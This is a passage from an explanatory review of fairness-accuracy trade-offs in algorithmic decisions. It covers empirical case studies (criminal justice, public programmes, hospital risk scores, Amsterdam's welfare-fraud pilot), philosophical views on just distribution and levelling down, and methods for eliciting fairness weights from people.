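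The 4% figure depends on what the court accepts as a legitimate reason for detaining one group more often. The researchers accepted only the number of prior convictions, sorted into four bands. If they had accepted every feature in the data, the figure would have been zero, because the constraint would not have changed any decisions.

All of these figures come from replaying past cases. They estimate what a court would lose compared with using the best single cut-off on the same predictions. They can't show whether crime would rise compared with judges' current decisions, because those decisions are not part of the comparison. The figures also use arrests as a proxy for crimes. If police arrested Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the records would exaggerate the difference in risk, and some of the 9% would reflect policing instead of lost safety.

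### Four public programmes with little loss

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Their four case studies covered programmes that can help only a limited number of people, properties or projects. Three were collaborations with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for their classrooms.

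| Setting | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year, among people with a history of mental health needs | 500 | White and non-white residents |
| San Jose, California | Safety violations in rental housing | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | Students who will not return to school next year | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
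| DonorsChoose | Projects that will miss their funding goal | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

The main objective was precision, the share of those selected who turned out to have the predicted need. The fairness metric was recall, the share of those in need whom the programme selected. Equal recall across groups is also called equal opportunity.

The researchers trained many models on older records, then used the next period's records to choose one and set a separate cut-off for each group. To find the cut-offs, they ranked people within each group and worked down the lists together, keeping recall equal across groups, until they had filled all the places. They then retrained the model on newer records and tested it, with the same number of places for each group, on a later period.

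Before the adjustment, the gap in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County to as much as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by less than one percentage point in every setting. In Johnson County, the models had reached white residents in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black residents in need. After the adjustment, the two rates were nearly equal.

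None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. With only five to ten test periods per setting, the tests could easily have missed a small loss, so the small size of the estimated changes is better evidence that little precision was lost. Even so, one percentage point is five people on the Johnson County list and 100 students on the El Salvador list. A significance test can't show whether 100 students are negligible, because that depends on how much weight the ministry puts on equal recall.

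Testing on a later period is more demanding than splitting one set of records at random, because it checks whether old cut-offs still work on new people. The results support the conclusion that these agencies could have chosen more evenly with little loss of precision, but they do not measure how much the outreach or inspections would have helped anyone.

### Why the estimates differ

Later measurements support neither result as a general rule. Liang and colleagues found a clear conflict in one of the two health datasets they examined and almost none in the other. In the German credit data, how much was given up depended on the fairness aim.

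Some of the disagreement comes from units, because "two points of precision" sounds much milder than "9% more violent crime" even when both describe the same result. Suppose the unconstrained rule in Broward County releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them commit a violent crime. A 9% increase is then about six more offenders, and the share of the 300 detainees who would have committed a violent crime falls by about two percentage points. That is still more than Rodolfa and colleagues found.

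The loss also depends on the fairness metric. In Broward County, changing the constraint alone cut the estimated loss by more than half. Better predictions can also reduce the loss from requiring equal recall, since perfect predictions would meet that requirement.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that they lost little precision because the programmes they studied had few places. When places are few, the cut-off is high on the list, where many people just above and below it are in need. A small shift in the cut-offs then transfers enough places to equalise recall. With more places, the cut-off is lower, fewer people near it are in need, and the shift has to be larger. El Salvador had 10,000 places for about 300,000 students a year, or roughly 3%, while the Broward County rules detained 30% of defendants. The explanation is plausible but has little direct support. When the researchers varied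 the number of places in Johnson County, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every number they tried.

They also expect larger losses where the data predict need much less accurately for one group than another. The size of the initial gap is a poor predictor of the loss, since El Salvador had the largest gap and no detectable loss.

Accuracy can also drop sharply as a designer demands more fairness. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, show that this can happen near the fair end of the accuracy-fairness frontier when the other features only partly reveal group membership. Their evidence is theory and synthetic data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

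### When the system predicts the wrong thing

All of these estimates assume the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict. If it isn't, switching to a better target can improve both fairness and the main objective.

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score from one widely used algorithm. The algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness, and health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients because Black patients have less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

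In an invented example, one patient has five chronic conditions but struggles to get appointments, and costs 6,000 dollars a year. Another has three conditions, sees doctors regularly and costs 8,000 dollars. If there is only one place, an algorithm that gives it to the patient with the highest predicted cost will choose the healthier patient, even if its predictions are perfect.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

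A measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy can result from the choice of prediction target. A hospital that judged the new version by how well it predicted cost would probably have recorded a loss of accuracy and attributed it to fairness. If the purpose is to find the patients who most need care, the change improves both accuracy and equity, which is how *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes it.

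This remedy requires a better measure of what the decision maker cares about. Hospitals can count chronic conditions, but courts have no comparable record of crimes that never led to an arrest.

### Testing whether a fairer model exists

A model that is off the frontier can be made fairer with no trade-off, so it makes sense to check whether the current model has room to improve before asking how much fairness requires giving up. The last question in a typical American disparate-impact case is whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same legitimate purpose. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed a statistical test for this question in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*.

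Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the current model's accuracy for two groups and $U$ its unfairness. The model is improvable by chosen amounts if some other permissible model, marked with a dash, satisfies

$$A_1' \ge (1+\Delta_1)A_1, \qquad A_2' \ge (1+\Delta_2)A_2, \qquad U' \le (1-\Delta_f)U$$

By setting $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to zero and $\Delta_f$ to 0.2, an analyst can test whether a model could cut unfairness by a fifth without losing accuracy for either group. The analyst can also replace accuracy with another objective, such as the share of each group that gets treatment, and limit the search to models that meet legal or practical requirements.

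The analyst splits the data at random, uses one part to search for a better model, and uses the other to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. A model that only looks better because it fits the quirks of the first part will usually fail on the second. The analyst repeats this with several random splits and takes the median p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no such improvement were possible. At the 5% significance level, the median has to be below 2.5%. Using the median makes it harder for an analyst to get a preferred answer by splitting the data repeatedly until one split happens to produce it.

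Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. They found that a model could be both fairer and more accurate, and that large gains in fairness were possible with no loss of accuracy. They could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible with no loss of fairness.

The test is much better at showing that an alternative exists than at showing that none does. A negative result may mean that the current model is on the frontier, but the search may also have missed a better model, or the sample may have been too small to confirm one. A company should not be able to defend its model by reporting a weak search that found nothing. The test also needs a trustworthy record of the true outcome, so it can't by itself detect a poorly chosen target, such as health care cost.

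### Frontiers drawn from limited data

A designer who chooses a point on an estimated frontier may get a different compromise from the one on the chart. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse this for a designer who has to use one linear model for two groups. The designer minimises

$$w R_1 + (1-w) R_2$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two groups' average squared prediction errors and $w$ is the welfare weight on the first group. Moving $w$ from 0 to 1 traces out the frontier.

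With unlimited data, the designer would get exactly the compromise that $w$ describes. A limited sample raises the weighted error, and some of the estimation error shifts mistakes from one group to the other without changing the weighted total. If $w$ is 0.9, a rise of 0.01 in the first group's error cancels out a fall of 0.09 in the second group's, and the reverse is also possible. A designer who checks only the total would miss either change. This shift arises when the designer also has to estimate how the features are distributed in each group, and it can be larger when the features predict the outcome differently in the two groups.

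In simulations, the designer's model usually corresponded to a $w$ closer to the middle of the range than the one chosen. An organisation could therefore honestly publish the $w$ it chose and still run a system that reflects a different one.

Fallah and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error across the whole frontier that shrinks roughly with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving that limit takes about four times as many records from both groups. They also find that a lender that already knows the characteristics of all its applicants should collect more repayment records from the group with the larger weight or the more varied characteristics. A lender without that knowledge, facing two very different groups, should collect similar numbers from each, even if its weights are unequal.

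The theory is for a single model shared by both groups, but small samples can also make group-specific cut-offs unreliable. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues tried choosing the best model separately for each ethnic group. Only about 11% of the population was Hispanic, so the model that looked best for Hispanic residents probably did so by chance. The researchers think they therefore overestimated how precisely it would find Hispanic residents in need, and so reserved too few places for them. The resulting gap in recall was larger than with one model for everybody. When they resampled the data so that more than 20% of the population was Hispanic, the two methods did about equally well.

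### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Past records can't show what happens when a system is used on new applicants. Amsterdam tried to find out with Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, so a mistaken one is a burden on the applicant. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics and leaving out gender, nationality and age.

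Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

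Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on every measure except one, the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

On that measure, the first version was also almost twice as bad for applicants with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training records, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. On past applications, the gap almost disappeared. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

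The city thought the model was ready. It stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city stopped the project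 in November 2023 because it could not be sure of preventing discrimination.

The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. For example, if the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would occur in about 15% of such pilots.

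Unequal treatment continued after the pilot ended because the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own tests had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The pilot is good evidence that a correction can work on past applications and fail on new ones. It is weak evidence of how much was given up for the correction, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening and left no comparison group. To measure that, the city would have had to randomly assign live applications to caseworkers, the original model and the reweighted model. It would also have had to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications to count the errors each method missed.

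## Moral arguments about where to set the balance

Deciding whether to adopt a fairer rule requires a moral judgment as well as a measurement of what would be lost. In the lending example, equalizing approval rates reduces the bank's profit by 15, and someone has to judge whether closing the gap is worth that loss. Philosophers disagree about when giving more to people who have less justifies a smaller total, and some deny that weighing totals is the right way to decide.

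### Five views of a fair distribution

Derek Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) starts from an example by Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. It can move to a suburb, where the first child would flourish, or to a city, where the second would get better treatment. The first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel still thinks it more urgent to help the second child, who is worse off.

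Utilitarians would choose the suburb, because for them only the size of the benefits matters. They can still favour the poor, since the same amount of money usually does more good for someone who has little. In the advertising example, each additional Spanish-speaking enrolment means losing 2.9 English-speaking ones. A utilitarian would accept this only if enrolling a Spanish speaker did more than 2.9 times as much good as enrolling an English speaker, for example because Spanish-speaking applicants were much poorer.

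Prioritarians add a second reason to favour the poor. Parfit (1991), in the lecture *Equality or Priority?*, introduced the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Suppose an enrolment does a Spanish speaker 1.5 times as much good as an English speaker, and a benefit to someone that poor counts double. Each Spanish-speaking enrolment then counts as much as three English-speaking ones, which is just enough to justify moving the money. The extra weight depends on how badly off the person is, not on how well anyone else is doing. Alpha-fairness is one way to write this view as a formula, but prioritarians can still disagree about $\alpha$.

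Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Some add conditions, for example that the worse-off are not responsible for their position. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they would reject some sacrifices of welfare even if those sacrifices narrowed a gap.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are justified only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Machine learning researchers usually turn this into the maximin criterion. In the advertising example, maximin leads to parity if each language group's welfare is measured by its enrolment rate. If welfare is measured by living standards, and Spanish speakers would remain poorer however the budget was split, maximin leads to spending the whole budget on Spanish-language advertising.

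Machine learning research borrows loosely from Rawls. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, describe as "Rawlsian" a function that puts all the weight on the person with the lowest utility. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over a whole life, and he put equal liberties and fair opportunity first. The worst-off applicant at one bank may be comfortable by society's standards. Many systems also compare only group averages, although the worst-off individual may belong to the better-off group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a version that ignores welfare and measures fairness as the lowest accuracy score of any group.

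Sufficientarians care whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt writes in *On Inequality* that "what is morally important is that each should have enough", and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more. This view can favour the most efficient plan when there is not enough for everyone. If food assistance brings a household from too little food to enough, spending the whole budget on English ads does this for 39 applicants a day, and spending it all on Spanish ads does it for 20. A sufficientarian who wanted as many people as possible to have enough would choose the English ads.

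### The levelling-down objection

Parfit's best-known argument against egalitarianism concerns the claim that inequality is bad in itself. It has five steps:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
2. One way to remove it is to take something from the better-off and give nothing to anyone else.
3. Doing so would therefore make the outcome better in one respect.
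4. An outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

In the lending example, the bank can equalise approval rates by refusing 30 good applicants in group A, without making any more loans to group B. An egalitarian has to say that this outcome is better in some respect, but a prioritarian does not, because each refusal only makes the person refused worse off.

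Moderate egalitarians answer that they would condemn the refusals all things considered, because the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that a theory can reach sensible overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse, and he considers that error a reason to reject the theory.

Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, rejects the fourth step. He imagines that the wicked fare better than the good after death. Many people would think this unjust, and less unjust if the wicked fared worse, even though that would benefit nobody. If desert can make an outcome better in one respect without helping anyone, equality might too. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is therefore better in one respect than a world where only some people are,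 but he denies that anyone should blind the sighted. In *Equality, Priority or What?*, Temkin (2003) adds that giving priority to the worse-off is no substitute for equality.

Designers do not have to settle this dispute, because prioritarians and moderate egalitarians both reject pure levelling down in practice. Only someone who valued equality alone would always accept it.

### How software levels down

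Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the field has adopted that extreme position without meaning to, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Designers measure unfairness as a gap between groups, and they can close the gap either by raising the worse-off group's figure or by lowering the better-off group's.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital first reclassifies some borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, reclassifying more of them would lose too much accuracy, and a gap remains. The hospital could close it by reclassifying some borderline white patients as low-risk, but then more of the white patients' cancers would go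 undetected and no Black patient would be better off.

Fairness software tends to take this second step because it searches for the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint. Changing the model's least certain decisions loses little accuracy, and both groups contain such cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the examples they report, the gap narrowed partly because the better-performing group's figure fell. Reports usually give only the size of the gap and the overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell who gained and who lost.

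Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a lower figure for one group does not prove levelling down, because the change may be necessary to help the other group. This matters most when places are limited, as in a school programme with 10,000 places, because a place taken from one group is redistributed to someone in another. Missing a cancer in one group, however, frees nothing of comparable value for anyone else.

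The same risk arises in a deployed system, Meta's Variance Reduction System, which Meta built under a legal settlement to even out which groups see certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that, in tests with real ads, the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures but also made the ads more expensive for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's metrics contain no safeguard against this.

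Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap with a minimum rate for every group. For example, *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, can require a model to find at least 70% of the positive cases in each group. This is closer to sufficiency than to equality, since a model that finds 70% of cases in one group and 95% in another would pass. A minimum rate usually loses more accuracy than a limit on the gap, because the system has to change decisions made with higher confidence. It also requires a justification for the chosen minimum, here 70%.

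A designer who wants people to have enough might require that equal shares of each group end up above some threshold of welfare. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* points out that a system could meet this requirement by lowering the share in every group. To prevent this, the designer has to set a minimum for the share in each group.

Levelling down is sometimes defensible. American colleges have historically given prestigious men's sports far more money than women's. That advantage is unjustified, and most colleges could not afford to fund every programme at the same level, so equality may require cutting the men's budgets. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled on the state's marriage law, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to same-sex couples. Neither justification applies to a system that makes groups more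 equal by detecting fewer cancers.

### When every group loses

Pure levelling down hurts one group and does not affect the other. Hu and Chen proved that a tighter fairness constraint can make both groups and the decision maker worse off.

They studied a linear support vector machine, a model that draws a straight boundary through the data and gives favourable decisions to everyone on one side. Their constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary. Researchers use this covariance as a proxy for the gap in decisions between groups because it is easier to compute with. A group's welfare is the share of its members who get a favourable decision.

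When the designer tightens the fairness limit, the decision boundary moves. If the move is small enough to cross nobody, every decision stays the same, even though the model now fits its training data less well. A larger move changes decisions at particular points, and at some of them the only change is that someone loses a favourable decision. After several such changes, both groups may have fewer favourable decisions than before. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* reports that this happens to men and women in US census data over some ranges of the limit.

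The proof shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. The result depends on a constraint tight enough to affect the model and a welfare measure that counts every approval as a benefit, even if the loan ends in default. It also depends on the groups sharing a single boundary. A bank that can set separate cut-offs but must equalise approval rates will normally choose a common rate between the two original rates, so at most one group loses approvals. Hu and Chen expect similar results with other constraints of the kind they studied, and a team that uses one should check each group's approvals at every setting, as well as the gap between groups.

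### Rights and weights

In all the arguments so far, a rule is judged by what people end up with. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, use diabetes screening to show what can go wrong when designers don't judge rules this way. They built risk models from a US health survey of 18,000 people and assumed that a test benefits anyone whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%.

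A model without data on race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. As a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have a test that did them more harm than good.

Equalising screening rates caused similar harm. With the more accurate model, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients were above the 1.5% cut-off. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would raise the cut-off to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for white patients, so some people in both groups would get the wrong decision. No budget limits the number of tests here, so skipping an Asian patient's test does not free up a test for anyone else.

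Someone may still hold that people have a right not to have their race used in a decision about them, whatever the results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call this a deontological view, meaning that an act is right if it follows certain moral rules. They accept that the view is defensible, but ask its supporters to acknowledge the harm to patients. They also mention a worry that using race in medicine encourages false beliefs about inherent differences between races. That objection is about consequences, so a hospital can weigh it against missed diagnoses, whereas a right is supposed to hold even when respecting it does more harm than good.

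A right therefore enters the design as a constraint. The designer first discards every rule that violates it, then chooses the best of the rest. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". A penalty weight instead allows a violation whenever avoiding it would sacrifice enough of something else. With a weight of 0.3 per percentage point, a bank would remove a disparity if doing so meant a loss of 0.29 per point, but leave it in place if the loss were 0.31. Someone who thinks the disparity violates a right would not accept that an extra 0.02 makes it permissible. A constraint still has a shadow price, which measures how much is given up to respect the right, but on this view a high shadow price is no reason to loosen the constraint.

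Anyone who treats fairness as a right has to choose which constraint that right imposes before a computer can help apply it. A right not to have one's race considered rules out separate cut-offs for racial groups, while a right to equal error rates will often require them. The impossibility results also show that a designer cannot satisfy every fairness metric at once when base rates differ.

A right to equal treatment does not prevent levelling down either. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access only because neither group had a public pool to use. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise such remedies for expressing contempt for the excluded group. On that view, people have a right to equal concern, which is harder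 to write as a formula than equal treatment.

### The goal, the data and the budget

Some critics think there are questions to settle before looking for the right balance. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that research on algorithmic fairness tends not to examine the institution that uses the system. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail people for crimes they have not yet committed would still object if error rates were equal. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but according to Narayanan none has allowed an independent audit of whether the products predict job performance. If a tool has almost no accuracy, there is little point in deciding how much of it to give up for fairness.

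Narayanan notes that an agency could spend less of its budget on prediction and use the money to help more people, which does more good under some conditions. In their study of rides to court, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that instead of providing rides, a county could discourage judges from jailing people who miss a court date. That would reduce the harm of missing a date for everyone, including those who live far from the courthouse.

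The advertising example shows how much a fixed budget can matter. At a constant rate of return, GetCalFresh could keep its 400 dollars a day of English ads and add about 284 dollars a day of Spanish ads. Spanish speakers would then make up 23% of enrolments, and the total would rise from 39 a day to about 53. No English speaker would lose out compared with the all-English plan. Reaching the same share within the original budget would cut the total to about 31.

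However, if GetCalFresh spent all 684 dollars of the larger budget on English ads, it could expect about 67 enrolments a day, so parity now means forgoing about 14 enrolments instead of 8. Extra money makes both plans better than the old ones, but it does not remove the choice between them. Better data would not always remove it either, since even perfect predictions violate demographic parity when base rates differ.

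Narayanan agrees that a choice remains. In 2016, journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery covered white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that how far a company should go to offset the effects of past segregation is a political question that no fairness metric can answer. A public body still has to pick a point on the frontier, so the critique is strongest as advice to question the goal, the data and the budget first.

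### No principle for the last step

Researchers in Zurich have tried to turn these moral questions into a design procedure. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, ask designers and the people affected to settle six matters:

1. how to measure the decision maker's benefit
2. how to measure the decision subjects' benefit
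3. which groups to compare
4. which members of those groups have equal claims
5. which pattern of distribution is just: equality, maximin, priority or sufficiency
6. how much of the decision maker's benefit to give up when it conflicts with fairness

The first five choices define the two axes of a frontier, and the sixth picks a point on it.

The researchers illustrate the procedure with the German credit data. An imagined panel decides to compare men and women, to count only people who would repay, and to apply maximin. They then try about 40,000 combinations of cut-offs and find 35 rules on the frontier. The bank would lose money under most of them. They suggest that the panel might prefer three of the profitable rules, because rules that are better for the bank would give up a lot of fairness for a little more profit.

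The fourth choice affects this result at least as much as the choice of maximin. The fairness score counts only people who would repay, so it rises with every loan to one of them and never falls when someone else defaults. Lending to everybody would therefore get the highest possible score, even though a default seriously harms the borrower in the same example.

The sixth choice is not based on a theory. Hertweck and colleagues say that their framework offers "no principled solution" and that the chosen point expresses how much the people consulted care about each side. "A lot of fairness for a little profit" compares utility points with Deutsche Marks, so it assumes an exchange rate between them.

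The bank's profit ultimately goes to people, such as shareholders and savers, so a utilitarian would settle this step by adding their benefits to the borrowers' and choosing the rule with the highest total. A prioritarian would do the same but give extra weight to people who are worse off. The Zurich framework cannot do this because it applies its theory of justice only to the decision subjects and puts the bank's profit on a separate axis. Including everyone would give a definite answer only after someone had compared a shareholder's gain with a borrower's and, for the prioritarian, chosen how much extra weight the worse-off should get.

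Few people could state such weights in advance. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how they rank competing values only by choosing between specific policies. If Lindblom was right, it makes sense for a panel to see the frontier before naming a weight.

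## Finding the weights by asking people and by studying past decisions

After a panel has looked at the frontier, analysts still have to turn its opinions into a number that software can use. They get this number either by asking people or by working backwards from decisions an organisation has already made.

### From answers to weights

The simplest way to ask is to show people a menu of outcomes and let them pick one. In the lending example with three kinds of weaker applicants, narrowing the gap in approval rates from 20 points to 10 costs the bank 0.20 per point, and narrowing it further costs 0.50 per point. A manager who picks the 10-point gap therefore has a penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0.20 and 0.50. The manager never has to think about $\lambda$, but this method leaves a wide range of possible values.

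The analyst can narrow the range by asking the manager to compare two options at a time. The first question could be whether the manager would close another point at a cost of 0.35, and the next would use 0.275 or 0.425, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so three questions shrink its width from 0.30 to less than 0.04.

Real answers are less tidy, so analysts often fit a statistical model to many comparisons. A common one gives the chance that someone chooses plan A over plan B as

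$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W_A - W_B)}}$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the scores that the person's weights give the two plans. People usually pick the plan with the higher score but sometimes slip when the scores are close. The analyst looks for the weights that make the actual answers most likely.

A multiple price list orders the comparisons by amount. An analyst might ask whether 100 pesos should go to a poor family or to a better-off one, then raise the second amount to 110, then 120. A respondent who switches to the better-off family at 150 values a peso for the poor family at about 1.5 pesos for the other. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used price lists to find out which households 429 Mexican residents thought should come first for social assistance.

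In other methods, people judge the importance of each goal directly. In direct weighting, a person gives the least important goal a score of 1 and scores the others by how many times more important they are. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, cite evidence that people do not reliably give the same scores when they repeat this exercise. They prefer the analytic hierarchy process, in which a person compares the goals two at a time and rates how much more important one is on a scale from 1 to 9.

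Zhang and colleagues used the example of a lender that may be treating applicants under 26 unfairly. They took the German credit data and counted a repaid loan as a profit of 2,000 dollars and a default as a loss of 10,000. They then drew 10,000 random pairs of cut-offs, one for younger and one for older applicants. They discarded about half, because one group's approval rate was less than 80% of the other's, and charted the rest. The charts show a policymaker how profit varies with the gaps in approval rates and error rates. The policymaker then rates the three goals.

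Suppose the policymaker rates profit as 3 times as important as equal approval rates and 5 times as important as equal error rates, and equal approval rates as 2 times as important as equal error rates. These invented ratings form a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/5 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. With three goals, a shortcut is to multiply the ratings in each row, take the cube root, and divide it by the sum of the three cube roots. This gives 0.65 for profit, 0.23 for equal approval rates and 0.12 for equal error rates.

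The ratings are slightly inconsistent, since 3 times 2 is 6, not 5. The method measures this inconsistency by how far the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds the number of goals. Here the eigenvalue is 3.004, which is close enough to 3. If the policymaker had instead rated equal error rates as 5 times as important as profit, the ratings would be circular. The eigenvalue would be 4.43, and the analyst should ask the policymaker for new ratings.

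Even consistent ratings do not set an exchange rate between profit and the approval gap, because the rate also depends on how much each can vary. Suppose the available cut-offs change profit by up to 100 dollars per applicant and the approval gap by up to 50 percentage points, and the analyst rescales both to run from 0 to 1. The weights above then value a one-point reduction in the gap at about 71 cents per applicant. If profit could vary by 300 dollars, the same weights would value it at 2.13 dollars. Someone who calls profit "three times as important" probably has neither figure in mind. Showing the policymaker the charts first helps, but it would help more to state the resulting exchange rate and ask whether it sounds right.

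### Letting participants build the rule

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, has the people involved build the decision rule. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance and local poverty. The researchers used the answers to model each participant's priorities.

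For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which awards points by position. Participants don't have to agree on a weight, but they do have to accept the voting rule and a decision about how much each group's votes count. Lee and colleagues reported that the process led to a fairer distribution of food and exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation had been making decisions.

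### A survey on the food-assistance budget

For GetCalFresh, Koenecke and colleagues recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats for an online survey, of whom 1,532 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each respondent learned that Spanish speakers make up 23% of people below the poverty line in San Diego and then saw one of five versions of the trade-off.

The 318 people who saw the "high trade-off" version chose between six plans for splitting the ad budget. The most efficient plan produced the most enrolments, 8% of them Spanish-speaking. The others produced fewer enrolments but a larger Spanish-speaking share. Respondents compared all 15 pairs of plans, and the plan a person chose most often counted as their favourite. The researchers broke ties in favour of the plan with the smaller Spanish-speaking share, so the method leans slightly towards efficiency.

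After adjusting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the most efficient plan. In the "low trade-off" version, the figures were 26% and 46%. Most people in both parties were willing to give up some enrolments to reach more Spanish speakers, though the majority was narrow among Republicans.

The two versions gave surprisingly similar results. According to the researchers, a Spanish-speaking enrolment cost as much as six English-speaking ones in the first version and three in the second. If respondents had been weighing one kind of enrolment against the other, more of them should have chosen the efficient plan in the first version. Many may instead have been looking for a plan close to 23%, the only benchmark they had. Among Democrats, the plan nearest that figure won the largest share of its comparisons in both versions.

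Some respondents chose based on language rather than efficiency. In the other three, hypothetical versions, enrolling an English speaker cost the same as enrolling a Spanish speaker, three times as much, or six times as much. Republicans were still the group most likely to want the plan with the most English speakers, even when it produced the fewest enrolments. Koenecke and colleagues infer that the true preference for efficiency is probably weaker than the main results suggest.

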